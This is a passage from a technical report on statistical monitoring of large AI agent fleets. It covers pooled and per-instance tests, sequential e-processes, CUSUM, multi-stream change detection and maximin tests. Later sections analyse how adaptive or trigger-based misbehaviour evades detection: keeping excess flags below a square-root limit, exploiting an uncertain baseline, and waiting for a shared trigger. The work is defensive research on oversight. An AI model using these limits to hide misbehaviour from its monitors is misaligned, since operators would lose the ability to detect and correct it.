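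They say the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table does not show this clearly, because the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 to 1 and about 11 at 100 to 1, and the false-positive rates differ. But adding the largest scores should cause the advantage to narrow. If scores are normally distributed and k is 5, the five highest scores among 100 benign requests add up to about 10 on average, compared with about 14 among 1,000. Five harmful requests that each score 2.5 would stand out in the smaller cluster, but in the larger one they would usually not be among the top five.

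### Magnet

Another way to narrow the search is to group sessions by user. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector that starts with expert-written lists of the components that different kinds of attack require. A language model reads the agent's output from each session and marks which components it contains. The detector keeps a running record of the components each user has obtained, and flags the user when this record covers a large enough share of the list for any one attack.

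The record is a union, so it counts each distinct component once, even if that component was obtained 50 times. Magnet doesn't compare pairs of sessions, so its computation grows linearly with the number of sessions.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. One judged each session separately, and the other selected a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together. They used 336 scenarios, apparently half of them attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector found, precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, and the F1 score combines the two.

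| Detector | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet found many more attacks than the separate detector with little loss of precision. The separate detector's precision was 96.2%, and Magnet's F1 score implies about 95%. Most of the gain seems to come from reading a user's sessions together, because the detector that used 20 messages found only about five fewer attacks than Magnet, a small difference in a test of this size.

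The set of components found across a user's sessions never shrinks, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the user's history. Suppose an attack has five components, Magnet flags users who have obtained at least three, and each benign session has an independent 1% chance of containing each component. Magnet would then flag 0.8% of benign users after 10 sessions and 74% after 100. In Isak and Dressman's tests, adding benign sessions hardly changed the F1 scores. But a web developer who regularly builds login pages and email tools would collect components much faster than most users. An operator might therefore want to count only recent sessions or raise the threshold for long histories.

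Magnet can detect only attacks that its experts have listed, and it was tested on only two kinds, phishing and incendiary devices. It also combines only sessions with the same user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest grouping by payment method, device or IP address as well, since these are harder to vary across accounts. Anthropic has used shared payment methods and synchronised timing to help show that apparently separate accounts were working together.

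## Testing continuously while the fleet runs

The tests so far are run once, on ten days of data. But an operator who sees new flag counts every evening will want to raise an alarm on the first evening that justifies one. A fixed-sample test can't be used this way, because its false-alarm rate holds only if the data are tested once.

### What daily checks do to the size

Suppose the operator tests the running total every evening at the 1% level, recalculating the cutoff for the number of days so far. In a healthy fleet, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% after ten evenings, 10% after 100 and 13% after a year. The chance grows slowly because successive totals share most of their data, but it keeps growing. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that repeated testing at a fixed level can, in theory, push it to 100% if the data never run out.

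Medical statisticians encountered the problem of repeated testing in clinical trials. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level on each look brings the overall rate back to 5%, but researchers have to set the number of looks beforehand, which isn't possible when a fleet is monitored indefinitely.

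Tests designed for continuous checking avoid the rise in false positives that repeated checking causes in conventional tests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no real effect and tested each one after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The conventional test's false-positive rate rose far above 5%, while the rate for a test designed for continuous use stayed below 5%.

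### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published the first general solution in 1945. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a running sum, so the operator can update it every evening. In Case A, where every instance's flag rate rises by 10%, the fleet's expected count goes from 100 flags a day to 110. A day with x flags therefore adds

x ln(1.1) − 10 ≈ 0.0953x − 10.

Days with 105 or more flags raise the sum, and quieter days lower it. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* works as follows:

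1. Start the sum at zero, and choose an upper and a lower threshold.
2. Add each day's contribution.
3. Raise an alarm if the sum reaches the upper threshold, accept the null if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise wait for another day's data.

For size α and miss probability β, Wald's thresholds are ln[(1 − β)/α] and ln[β/(1 − α)]. The argument for the upper threshold resembles the proof of the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Every data set that triggers an alarm is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable under the alternative as under the null. These data sets together have probability of about 1 − β under the alternative, so their total probability under the null is at most about α.

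With α at 1% and β at 20%, the thresholds are 4.38 and −1.60. The test then takes about 6.6 days on average in Case A and 3.3 days in a healthy fleet, ignoring the small amount by which the sum overshoots a threshold. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates always takes 10.3 days. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent, identically distributed observations, no test with error rates this low has a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

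The saving is attractive when each observation is expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) used Wald's test to check, before release, whether a change had made an agent worse, and reports needing 78% fewer trials. The test can also monitor individuals. In 2003, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that it could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered patients, well before investigators did.

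### E-values and e-processes

The lower threshold is less useful for a deployed fleet, since the operator will keep monitoring regardless of what the test concludes. Without that threshold, the test's only rule is to raise an alarm if the evidence ever becomes strong enough. *E-values* give a general way to write such rules.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define an e-value as the value of a non-negative statistic whose expectation under the null is at most 1. They interpret it as the result of a bet against the null. A gambler stakes 1 unit at odds that are fair or worse if the null is true, so a return of 100 units is a reason to doubt the null. Under the null, the chance of such a return is at most 1/100, because a higher chance would by itself push the expectation above 1.

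The likelihood ratio is an e-value. Its expectation under the null is Σ p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x), which is the sum of p₁(x), or 1.

An *e-process* is a sequence of such values whose expectation is still at most 1 when the operator decides when to stop by looking at the data. Applied to an operator who stops as soon as the process reaches 100, the same argument shows that the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1% (Ville's inequality). The operator can therefore check every evening, or after every session, and still have a 1% test. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) also states the converse, that every valid sequential test is equivalent to putting a threshold on some e-process.

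In Case A, the logarithm of the process gains an average of 110 × 0.0953 − 10 ≈ 0.48 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) a day. At that rate, it takes about 9.5 days to reach the threshold of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. This estimate, like the others below, divides the threshold by the average daily gain. Checking only once a day adds about a day, because the process usually overshoots the threshold. Individual runs vary widely. With evening checks, the alarm comes within five days about one time in six, within ten days nearly 60% of the time and within 20 days about 90% of the time.

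The fixed-sample test detects Case A 78% of the time after ten days, more often than the e-process, which allows early stopping but has a stricter threshold. On day ten, the fixed-sample test requires 1,075 flags, a likelihood ratio of about 12, while the e-process requires a ratio of 100, or 1,098 flags.

The operator also has to guess the size of the rise to tune the process, whereas a fixed cutoff on the total is the best test for any increase common to all instances. If the true rise is 5%, a process tuned to 10% gains less than 0.01 nats a day and would take about 600 days to reach 100, compared with 37 days for one tuned to 5%. An operator who doesn't know which rise to expect can run both processes and average them, since the average of two e-processes is an e-process. The average reaches 100 by the time either process reaches 200, so averaging requires at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats,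 of extra evidence. For a 10% rise, this delays detection by about a day and a half.

### Multiplying or averaging over instances

Each instance can have its own e-process, and the operator then has to combine all 10,000 into one by multiplying or averaging them. This choice corresponds to the one between pooled and per-instance statistics.

If the instances are independent, the product of their e-values is also an e-value. In Case A, multiplying the 10,000 likelihood ratios gives the likelihood ratio for the fleet total, so the product is the pooled process described above.

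In Case B, one unknown instance has 1 expected flag a day instead of 0.01. The logarithm of its process gains an average of ln(100) − 0.99 ≈ 3.6 nats a day, while that of a benign instance's process, tuned to the same alternative, loses 0.94. Multiplying all 10,000 processes together would lose more than 9,000 nats a day, far outweighing the culprit's gain. Averaging them avoids this because a benign instance's process can't fall below zero. The average reaches 100 once the culprit's process reaches 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which takes about 3.8 days at 3.6 nats a day. The expected time is nearer 4.4 days because each flag adds 4.6 nats at once, so the process overshoots the threshold.

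The operator could instead multiply together processes tuned to the same tiny rise in every instance, which amounts to watching the total. In Case B, watching the total yields only 0.0049 nats of evidence a day, so detection takes about 940 days.

| Combination | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Product over instances | 9.5 days | 940 days |
| Average over instances | more than a century | 3.8 days |
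| Half the stake on each | 10.9 days | 4.0 days |

In the first two rows, each process is tuned to the case it is tested on. The last row averages two e-processes: the product tuned to a 10% common rise and the average tuned to one bad instance. This combined process is nearly as fast as the better method in both cases, so an operator who can't tell which kind of misbehaviour to expect loses little by using it.

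Vovk and Wang describe *U-statistics*, which include the two extremes and combinations between them. A U-statistic multiplies the e-values within every group of a given size and then averages over the groups. A group size of one gives the plain average, and a group of all the instances gives the product. If the operator assumes that each instance is bad with probability e, the fleet's likelihood ratio ∏[(1 − e) + e Lᵢ] is a weighted average of U-statistics of every size. Suppose 100 instances are bad and each has one excess flag every ten days. The fleet total rises as in Case A, so the pooled process takes about 9.5 days to reach 100, but the mixture with e at 1% takes about four.

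Vovk and Wang point out that the average also remains valid under any dependence between the e-values, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The product may not be valid when the e-values are dependent. For example, if two instances always have the same e-value, which is 10 with probability 10% and zero otherwise, their product reaches 100 with probability 10%, ten times the 1% permitted.

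Averaging protects against correlated counts but not against a baseline that is too low, which raises the expectations themselves. If the true benign flag rate is 5% above the assumed one, the pooled Case A process drifts slightly upwards in a healthy fleet and will eventually raise a false alarm.

### Misbehaviour that starts later

All these calculations assume that misbehaviour begins when monitoring does. In a healthy fleet the pooled Case A process loses 0.47 nats a day, so after 100 good days it is at about −47. If every instance's flag rate then rose by 10%, the process would take another 106 days to reach ln 100.

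The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the sum fall below zero. If z is the day's contribution to the log-likelihood ratio, the rule is

Rₜ = max(0, Rₜ₋₁ + zₜ)

with R₀ = 0. The operator raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold h. This is equivalent to running Wald's test with a lower threshold of zero and restarting it every time it accepts the null.

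Because CUSUM keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm. The usual measure of its false alarms is therefore the *average run length*, the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, for a given large average run length, CUSUM has nearly the smallest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal.

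A long average run length does not rule out frequent early alarms, since a few very long runs can make up for many short ones. Ramdas studies *e-detectors*, which limit early false alarms as well. An e-detector is like an e-process, except that the upper limit on its expected value grows by 1 with each time step. If an alarm is raised when the e-detector reaches b, the average run length is at least b steps, and the chance of a false alarm in the first t steps is at most t/b. CUSUM fits this framework. With daily steps and b = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten days is at most 1%, as in the fixed-sample test.

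The threshold for R is then ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The pooled CUSUM takes about 14 days to detect Case A, no matter when the change occurs. An average of e-detectors is an e-detector, so for Case B the operator can again average over the instances. The culprit's own process then has to reach 10 million, which takes about 4.5 days.

Operators who track many instances this way also have to give up the usual error rates for multiple tests. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) shows why. If the average run length is finite, a healthy fleet eventually raises an alarm, and that alarm is false. Anyone who stops at the first alarm is then certain to have made a false detection, so no limit below 100% on these error rates can hold at every stopping time. The paper proposes *error over patience*, which measures errors against the time spent monitoring.

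### When an unknown group changes

When more than one instance has gone bad, but not the whole fleet, the operator doesn't know which instances changed or when. Statisticians have studied this problem in sensor networks, where each sensor produces a stream of data.

Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding up the CUSUMs of the individual streams. This method stores one number per stream and allows the streams to change at different times. Mei proved that the sum asymptotically minimises the detection delay for every possible combination of affected streams.

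Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, objected that the sum includes noise from all the unaffected streams. For each possible starting time, they instead add up

ln[1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(ℓᵢ)]

where ℓᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio of stream i since that time, with the size of the change estimated from the data, and p₀ is an assumed fraction of affected streams. They raise an alarm when the largest of these sums is high enough. The formula is the likelihood ratio for a fleet with some bad instances, with an unknown starting date added. A stream with weak evidence contributes almost nothing.

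*Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) modifies this statistic and compares the methods on 10,000 streams of normally distributed measurements. Each affected stream's mean rose by one standard deviation, and every method averaged about 5,000 steps before a false alarm. The table gives the average detection delay in steps.

| Streams that change | Most extreme stream | Mei's sum of CUSUMs | Chan's modified mixture |
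|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sum of CUSUMs takes more than seven times as long to detect a change in one stream as tracking only the most extreme stream does, but it is much faster when all the streams change. Its threshold was 5,640, and ordinary noise from unchanged streams accounts for nearly all of that. This doesn't contradict Mei's optimality result, which assumes a fixed number of streams and an average run length that grows without limit. With 10,000 streams, an average run length of 5,000 steps is far too short for that result to apply.

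In Chan's theory, the best possible detection delay depends on how many streams are affected. If that number is below roughly the logarithm of the average run length, here 8.5, the delay is inversely proportional to the number affected. If more streams are affected, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the total number of streams, multiplied by a constant that extends the detection boundary for sparse mixtures. Detection is immediate if enough streams are affected.

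A fleet operator should expect much longer delays than these, which are for a change of one standard deviation. In Case A of the running example, each instance's daily count shifts by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

The assumed fraction p₀ needn't be accurate, and Xie and Siegmund found that setting it too high does less harm than setting it too low. To cover a wider range of fractions, they suggest running two versions in parallel with different values of p₀. In a test with 400 streams, a pair using 2% and 33% had shorter average delays than a single rule using 10%: 17.8 steps instead of 23.3 when one stream changed, and 12.3 instead of 14.4 when 40% changed. According to *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014), Xie and Siegmund's rule is asymptotically optimal to a high degree of accuracy for any value of p₀, so p₀ should not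 be read as the actual proportion affected.

The choice of method for a large fleet may depend on computation. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) criticises Xie and Siegmund's method for the amount of past data it has to store. Chan's compromise applies a similar transformation to each stream's CUSUM before adding them. It stores one number per stream, and in the comparison above it detected a single changed stream in 39.7 steps instead of 246.5.

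### Sequential tests for agents

Two recent systems apply these ideas to AI agents, one to single runs and the other to whole populations.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) tests one trajectory at a time, without pooling. A verifier model scores each step of an agent's work, and the test uses the scores so far to judge whether the final answer will be wrong. The null hypothesis is that the agent will succeed. For each step, a simple classifier learns to estimate how much more likely the scores are in failed runs than in successful ones, and this estimated likelihood ratio is the test statistic.

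If the ratio were exact, a threshold of 1/α would limit the false-alarm rate to α. Because the ratio is an estimate, the method sets its threshold from the highest value that each successful run in a calibration set reached. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematical and general questions. The table gives results for the question-answering set HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

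| Method | Failed runs detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Raw scores, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Early stopping also saved computation. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

A 31% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for restarting a doubtful calculation, but not for constantly monitoring 10,000 instances. With Sadhuka and colleagues' split of the error allowance, a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 765 successful calibration runs. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 instances would lower that rate to one in a million, which would require about 18 million runs. The method detects wrong answers, but Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that it could also be used to stop harmful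 runs early.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, May 2026) describes a system that monitors a fleet with a pooled statistic. The system regularly asks every agent the same questions and converts the answers into vectors. It then measures how much the whole collection of agents differs between dates and reduces each date to a single number. A *control chart* raises an alarm when the latest number is more than two or three standard deviations from the average of a reference period.

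In the main experiment, five agents based on GPT-4o-mini exchanged information about facts that kept changing. With a fixed reference period, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Using the most recent 200 time points as the reference largely prevented these false alarms. When one agent switched within ten steps to giving a planted answer up to 75% of the time, the chart raised several alarms in a row.

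A chart like this uses only the latest point, so it is slow to detect small lasting changes. A three-standard-deviation limit on the running example's daily total would take about 36 days to detect Case A, compared with 14 for CUSUM. It gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks if the measurements are normally distributed.

Helm and colleagues also simulated up to 100,000 agents, using simple programs in place of language models. In the larger populations, the chart used a panel of 100 agents that always included one of the bad ones, which a real operator could not arrange. If 100 of 100,000 agents were bad, a random panel of 100 would include at least one of them less than 10% of the time.

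An alarm from the chart does not identify the agent responsible. Helm and colleagues suggest charting each agent separately, but that would bring back the problem of multiple tests. Updating the reference period also has a drawback, because a sufficiently gradual change can become part of the baseline for normal behaviour.

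## Misbehaviour that adapts to the test

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test against an alternative that is fixed in advance. In practice, the pattern of misbehaviour may depend on the test. An agent that has read about the operator's monitoring could adapt its misbehaviour to avoid detection. Even without such intent, if an operator investigates every per-instance alarm and fixes the cause, most of the remaining misbehaviour will be the kind that per-instance tests miss.

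If the misbehaviour can adapt to the test, each test has its own worst case and the lemma no longer identifies a single best test. The total count detects Case A 78% of the time and Case B 2.2% of the time, while the per-instance test detects Case A 0.12% of the time and Case B 97% of the time. An operator who runs only one test and doesn't know which case to expect can count on a power of at most 2.2%.

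### Running both tests

The obvious remedy is to run both tests, each at half the permitted size. The overall false-alarm probability is then at most 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%. The cutoff for the total rises from 1,075 flags to 1,083, which lowers the power against Case A from 78% to 70%. (The normal approximation gives 79% and 71%.) The per-instance cutoff stays at five flags, so the power against Case B stays at 97%.

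An equal split is wasteful here, because the five-flag rule uses only 0.08% of its 0.5% allowance. If the operator gives the rest to the total, the total's cutoff falls to 1,076 and the power against Case A rises to 77%. That is about one percentage point lower than it would be without protection against Case B.

Choosing one of the two tests by coin toss would be much worse than running both, with a power of 39% against Case A and 50% against Case B. Running both works better because high counts are so rare in a healthy fleet that raising the cutoff slightly frees much of the allowed false-alarm rate for the other test.

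The pair is still weak between the two cases. If 40 instances are bad, with one expected excess flag each, it detects them only about 30% of the time. Adding the rule of six instances with three flags raises this to about 55%, but to keep the overall size below 1%, the operator has to raise the total's cutoff to 1,086, which lowers the power against Case A to 67%. Higher criticism, which tries many such cutoffs at once, is another way to improve detection between the two cases.

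### Maximin tests

Among tests of a given size, a *maximin* test has the highest minimum power over a chosen set of alternatives. To find one, the operator can assign weights to the alternatives, average them into a single alternative, and use the lemma to find the best test against it. The *least favourable distribution* is the set of weights for which the best test has the lowest average power.

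The likelihood-ratio test found this way is maximin if, for some weights, its power against every alternative in the set is at least its weighted average power. Any rival's lowest power is no higher than the rival's own weighted average, which by the lemma is no higher than that of the likelihood-ratio test. The rival's lowest power therefore cannot exceed the likelihood-ratio test's lowest power. A least favourable distribution does not always exist, but Lehmann and Romano note in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* that a sequence of distributions can usually take its place.

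If Cases A and B are the only alternatives, a nearly maximin test raises an alarm when there are at least 1,075 flags in total or at least eight on any one instance. The second condition adds about two billionths to the test's size, and the test has 78% power against each case. No test of size 1% can guarantee noticeably more power, because 78% is the most any such test achieves against Case A.

Few operators would choose this test, since it gives up 19 percentage points against Case B to gain one against Case A. Lehmann and Romano describe another criterion that avoids such uneven trade-offs. A test's shortfall against an alternative is the highest power that any test of the same size could have against it, minus the test's own power. The *most stringent* test has the smallest maximum shortfall.

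| Alarm rule | Case A | Case B | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 flags in total | 78% | 2.2% | 95 points |
| Five flags on any instance | 0.12% | 97% | 78 points |
| 1,083 in total or five on any instance | 70% | 97% | 8 points |
| 1,076 in total or five on any instance | 77% | 97% | 1 point |
| 1,075 in total or eight on any instance | 78% | 78% | 19 points |

The total count has its own guarantee over a different set of alternatives, which contains every way to allocate 100 expected excess flags among the instances. The fleet total has the same Poisson distribution, with mean 1,100, under every allocation, so the test on the total always has 78% power. Another test may have more power against a particular allocation, but none has more against Case A, which spreads the flags evenly. The test on the total is therefore maximin for this set, and Case A is the least favourable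 allocation.

The guaranteed power depends heavily on the choice of set. If the operator requires a guarantee against every allocation of just ten excess flags, the total is again the maximin test, but it guarantees only 2.2% power. If the set includes arbitrarily small amounts of misbehaviour, no test can guarantee power above its size. Lehmann and Romano acknowledge that choosing the set is difficult in practice, and one of their suggestions is to include only the alternatives that some test could detect with a given power.

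If swapping the instances' labels leaves the null and the set of alternatives unchanged, the operator can at least ignore those labels. Averaging any test over all possible relabellings gives a test with the same size and a lowest power that is no lower. To guarantee that size and power, the operator needs to know only how many instances have zero flags, one flag, two flags and so on. Lehmann and Romano give an example with yes-or-no trials, where only the number of successes remains after relabelling, and a test on that number is most stringent. Flag counts retain more information, because an instance with five flags still stands out after relabelling.

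### Huber's robust tests

A guarantee can also cover errors in the probabilities. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) traces this approach to a 1965 paper by the statistician Peter Huber. In Huber's model, a small fraction of the observations can come from any distribution, under both the null and the alternative. The test with the best guarantee limits each observation's likelihood ratio to a fixed range, then multiplies the ratios as usual, so that no single observation can dominate.

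Each hypothesis is now a set of distributions, and the least favourable pair is the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. Fauß and colleagues explain that in models like Huber's, the same pair is least favourable for every sample size and every cutoff. The observations are also independent in the worst case, so letting them depend on one another, while keeping each one's distribution within its set given the others, cannot raise the robust test's error probabilities above their worst-case values.

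Huber's limits suit session scores, where a score of 5 had a weight of about 3,000 that was mostly extrapolation, but they suit whole instances less well. Suppose the operator wants protection from odd but harmless instances and so allows 1 instance in 10,000 to have any flag rate under the null. A fleet in which 1 instance in 10,000 has ten expected flags then satisfies the null, so the operator can no longer detect anything like Case B. More generally, Fauß and colleagues note that overlapping sets are impossible to tell apart in the worst case, and that allowing for too much uncertainty makes a test perform poorly in ordinary conditions.

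Some descriptions of uncertainty do not yield a robust test of this kind. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the example of the set of all distributions within a given relative entropy of a central one.

### The square-root law

How much misbehaviour can a fleet contain without any test being able to detect it? Suppose the monitor produces M expected false flags across the fleet, and misbehaviour adds m more, spread evenly. The total is then a sufficient statistic, so it is enough to compare a Poisson distribution with mean M and one with mean M + m. The relative entropy between them is

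D = m − M ln(1 + m/M) ≤ m²/(2M).

For small m, the logarithm is close to m/M, so the terms proportional to m cancel and leave a term proportional to m². Halving the excess therefore reduces the evidence to a quarter.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, turn this kind of result into a limit on all possible tests. The gap between a test's power and its size cannot exceed the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(D/2), so

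power − size ≤ m / (2√M).

If m grows more slowly than √M, this limit shrinks to zero and every test becomes useless. If m grows faster than √M, the excess eventually outgrows the total's standard deviation, which is √M, and a simple cutoff on the total detects it almost every time. The number of excess flags that can go undetected is therefore proportional to √M.

In the running example, a test of size 1% on the total has a power of only 5% when misbehaviour adds about 22 flags. If the fleet is 100 times larger, so that M rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the test has the same power when misbehaviour adds about 215 flags. Ten times as many added flags can therefore go undetected in the larger fleet, though only a tenth as many per instance. If the monitor catches half of all misbehaving sessions, this means about 43 misbehaving sessions in the smaller fleet and 431 in the larger one. An operator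 who cares about total harm therefore has more to worry about as the fleet grows, even though the lowest detectable rate falls.

The law applies only when false flags can mask real ones. Without false flags, the rule of three applies: if misbehaviour is expected to produce three flags, the chance of seeing none is only 5%, whatever the size of the fleet.

The law first appeared in *steganography*, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files such as photographs. An inspector who searches a large collection of images has the same choice as a fleet operator, between testing images separately and pooling the results. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), compared three ways to pool the results of a detector that estimates how much data each image contains:

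- The number of images with a positive estimate is weakest against data concentrated in a few images, because it ignores how large each estimate is.
- The average estimate is about equally powerful however the data are distributed.
- A likelihood-ratio test that estimates the number of affected images, and how much each contains, is weakest against an even spread when the hidden total is small. When the total is large, it is weakest against a concentrated one.

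For all three methods, the amount that could go undetected grew as the square root of the number of images, provided the detector's errors had a finite variance. Ker also ran tens of millions of trials on 14,000 photographs, in which the average was generally the best method.

The finite-variance condition matters if an operator adds up raw scores. The errors of Ker's detector had such heavy tails that their variance was apparently infinite. In that case, averaging reduces noise more slowly, and the amount of misbehaviour that can go undetected grows faster than the square root of the number of sessions. Counting flags avoids this problem because each session adds at most one to the total.

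*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) later tested three ways to hide data in images against four detection methods and found close agreement with a square root law. In the lecture slides *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) describes a version of the law for data in which each item depends on the previous one. Ker also calls the contest between hiding and pooling a game with no "pure" solution, meaning that neither side has a single best fixed strategy, and lists good pooling rules among the open problems at the time.

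Radio engineers found the same law in *covert communication*, where a sender hides a transmission in background noise. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains it much as the fleet example does. Over n time slots, the total noise power varies by an amount proportional to √n, so a listener will notice a transmission that adds much more than that. The listener only has to measure total power, the counterpart of a total flag count, but must know the normal noise level.

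### An uncertain baseline

When the operator doesn't know the baseline exactly, a baseline error shared by the whole fleet shifts the total in proportion to the number of instances. In a large fleet, the undetectable excess therefore grows in proportion to the number of instances rather than its square root. The table shows the number of excess flags at which a test on the total has only 5% power after ten days.

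| Instances | Baseline known exactly | Baseline uncertain by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 68 | 350 |
| 1,000,000 | 215 | 3,400 |

Ker encountered this problem with some types of image, for which the detector's estimates were systematically too high. The bias was only about half a percent of an image's capacity, but it caused many false alarms in the pooled tests, because a constant bias looks the same as hidden data spread evenly over every image. Ker could remove the bias by calibrating on the right type of image, though the bias varied between sources. A test could also treat the bias as unknown and still detect data concentrated in a few images, but it would then miss data spread evenly. The dispersion test likewise can detect misbehaviour concentrated in a few instances, but not misbehaviour spread evenly across the fleet.

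The radio literature also finds that a hidden message can grow in proportion to time. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) describes several such models, in which the noise level is constant but unknown to the listener. These results concern what a listener can guarantee. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) points out that earlier work assumed the noise level least favourable to the listener, so the real chance of detection may be higher.

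The operator can restore the square root law by collecting enough benign data. With a concurrent control group as large as the monitored group, the difference between the two totals has a variance of 2M, so the undetected excess again grows as √M. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) finds a parallel to the law for detectors with imperfect knowledge of their source.

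### Choices that depend on earlier observations

So far the alternative could depend on the test but not on the data. In *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013) consider an adversary who sees all previous observations before choosing the distribution of the next one. The adversary chooses from a set P under the null and from a set Q under the alternative.

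The result depends on whether these sets are *convex*, which means that any random mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set. Brandão and colleagues prove that if both sets are closed and convex, and the possible observations are finite in number, adapting does not slow the exponential fall in the probability of a miss. The best exponent is

min D(p‖q), over all p in P and q in Q,

provided that this is finite. An adversary who chose the closest pair, p\* and q\*, and never changed would produce the same exponent. The best test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test between p\* and q\*.

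The proof uses the product of the ratios p\*(x)/q\*(x) over the observations. If the next ratio had an expected value above 1 for some q in Q, mixing a little of q into q\* would produce a distribution closer to p\*. Q is convex, so it contains that mixture, which contradicts the choice of q\* as the closest member. During misbehaviour, each ratio therefore has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the product, whatever the adversary does. In a healthy fleet, the logarithm of the product grows by at least D per observation on average, and the rest of the argument is the same as for the Chernoff–Stein lemma.

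In the running example, suppose a benign session has at most a 0.1% chance of a flag, and under the alternative every session has at least a 0.11% chance, whatever happened before. Both sets of probabilities are intervals, so they are convex, and their closest pair is Case A. For a test on the total, the guarantee holds even with limited data. Under the alternative, each session is at least as likely to draw a flag as in Case A, so the total is at least as likely to reach 1,075, and the power is at least 78%.

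Brandão and colleagues use coins to show why convexity matters. Suppose the null is a fair coin, and the adversary has two coins that land heads one third and two thirds of the time. By choosing between them at random for each flip, the adversary produces the same distribution of results as a fair coin. The fair coin is therefore a mixture of the two coins, even though it isn't in the original set. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, prove the square-root law for digital channels under a similar condition, that no mixture of the sender's signals looks like silence.

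The assumption that every session has a raised chance of a flag is harder for a fleet to meet. If an agent misbehaves only occasionally, many of its sessions may have exactly the benign distribution. If Q includes that distribution, the two distributions in the closest pair are identical and D is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Robust sequential tests can also remain valid when the contamination in the data changes in response to past observations. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes earlier work that built such tests from e-values based on Huber's limited ratios.

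### Shared triggers

In the extreme case, every copy of an agent behaves exactly like a benign one until some event occurs, such as a particular date or a change in its tools. Until then, the fleet's records have the same distribution under both hypotheses, so every test on them has power equal to its size. This applies to pooled, per-instance and sequential tests, and to tests that compare records with each other.

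Ker's slides call a system for hiding data *perfect* if its output has exactly the same distribution as ordinary files and is therefore undetectable. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* describes such systems as unlikely for complex media such as photographs, because nobody knows the exact distribution of ordinary photographs. This is less reassuring for agents, because an agent waiting for a trigger need not do anything unusual in the meantime, whereas someone who hides a message has to alter the file.

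A large fleet gives early warning if its instances start misbehaving independently of one another. Suppose each of 10,000 instances has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting each day. The first will probably start within a few days, while nearly all the others are still behaving well. If instead a single event with the same daily probability triggers every instance, the average wait is 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and then they all start at once.

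Clean records are weak evidence against a shared trigger. If the trigger has one chance to occur each day, a million clean sessions over ten days count as only ten observations, and the daily probability could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A full clean year would lower that limit to 0.8%, but doubling the fleet would not change it. A larger fleet does help if the trigger is in an individual task, because it will encounter more kinds of task.

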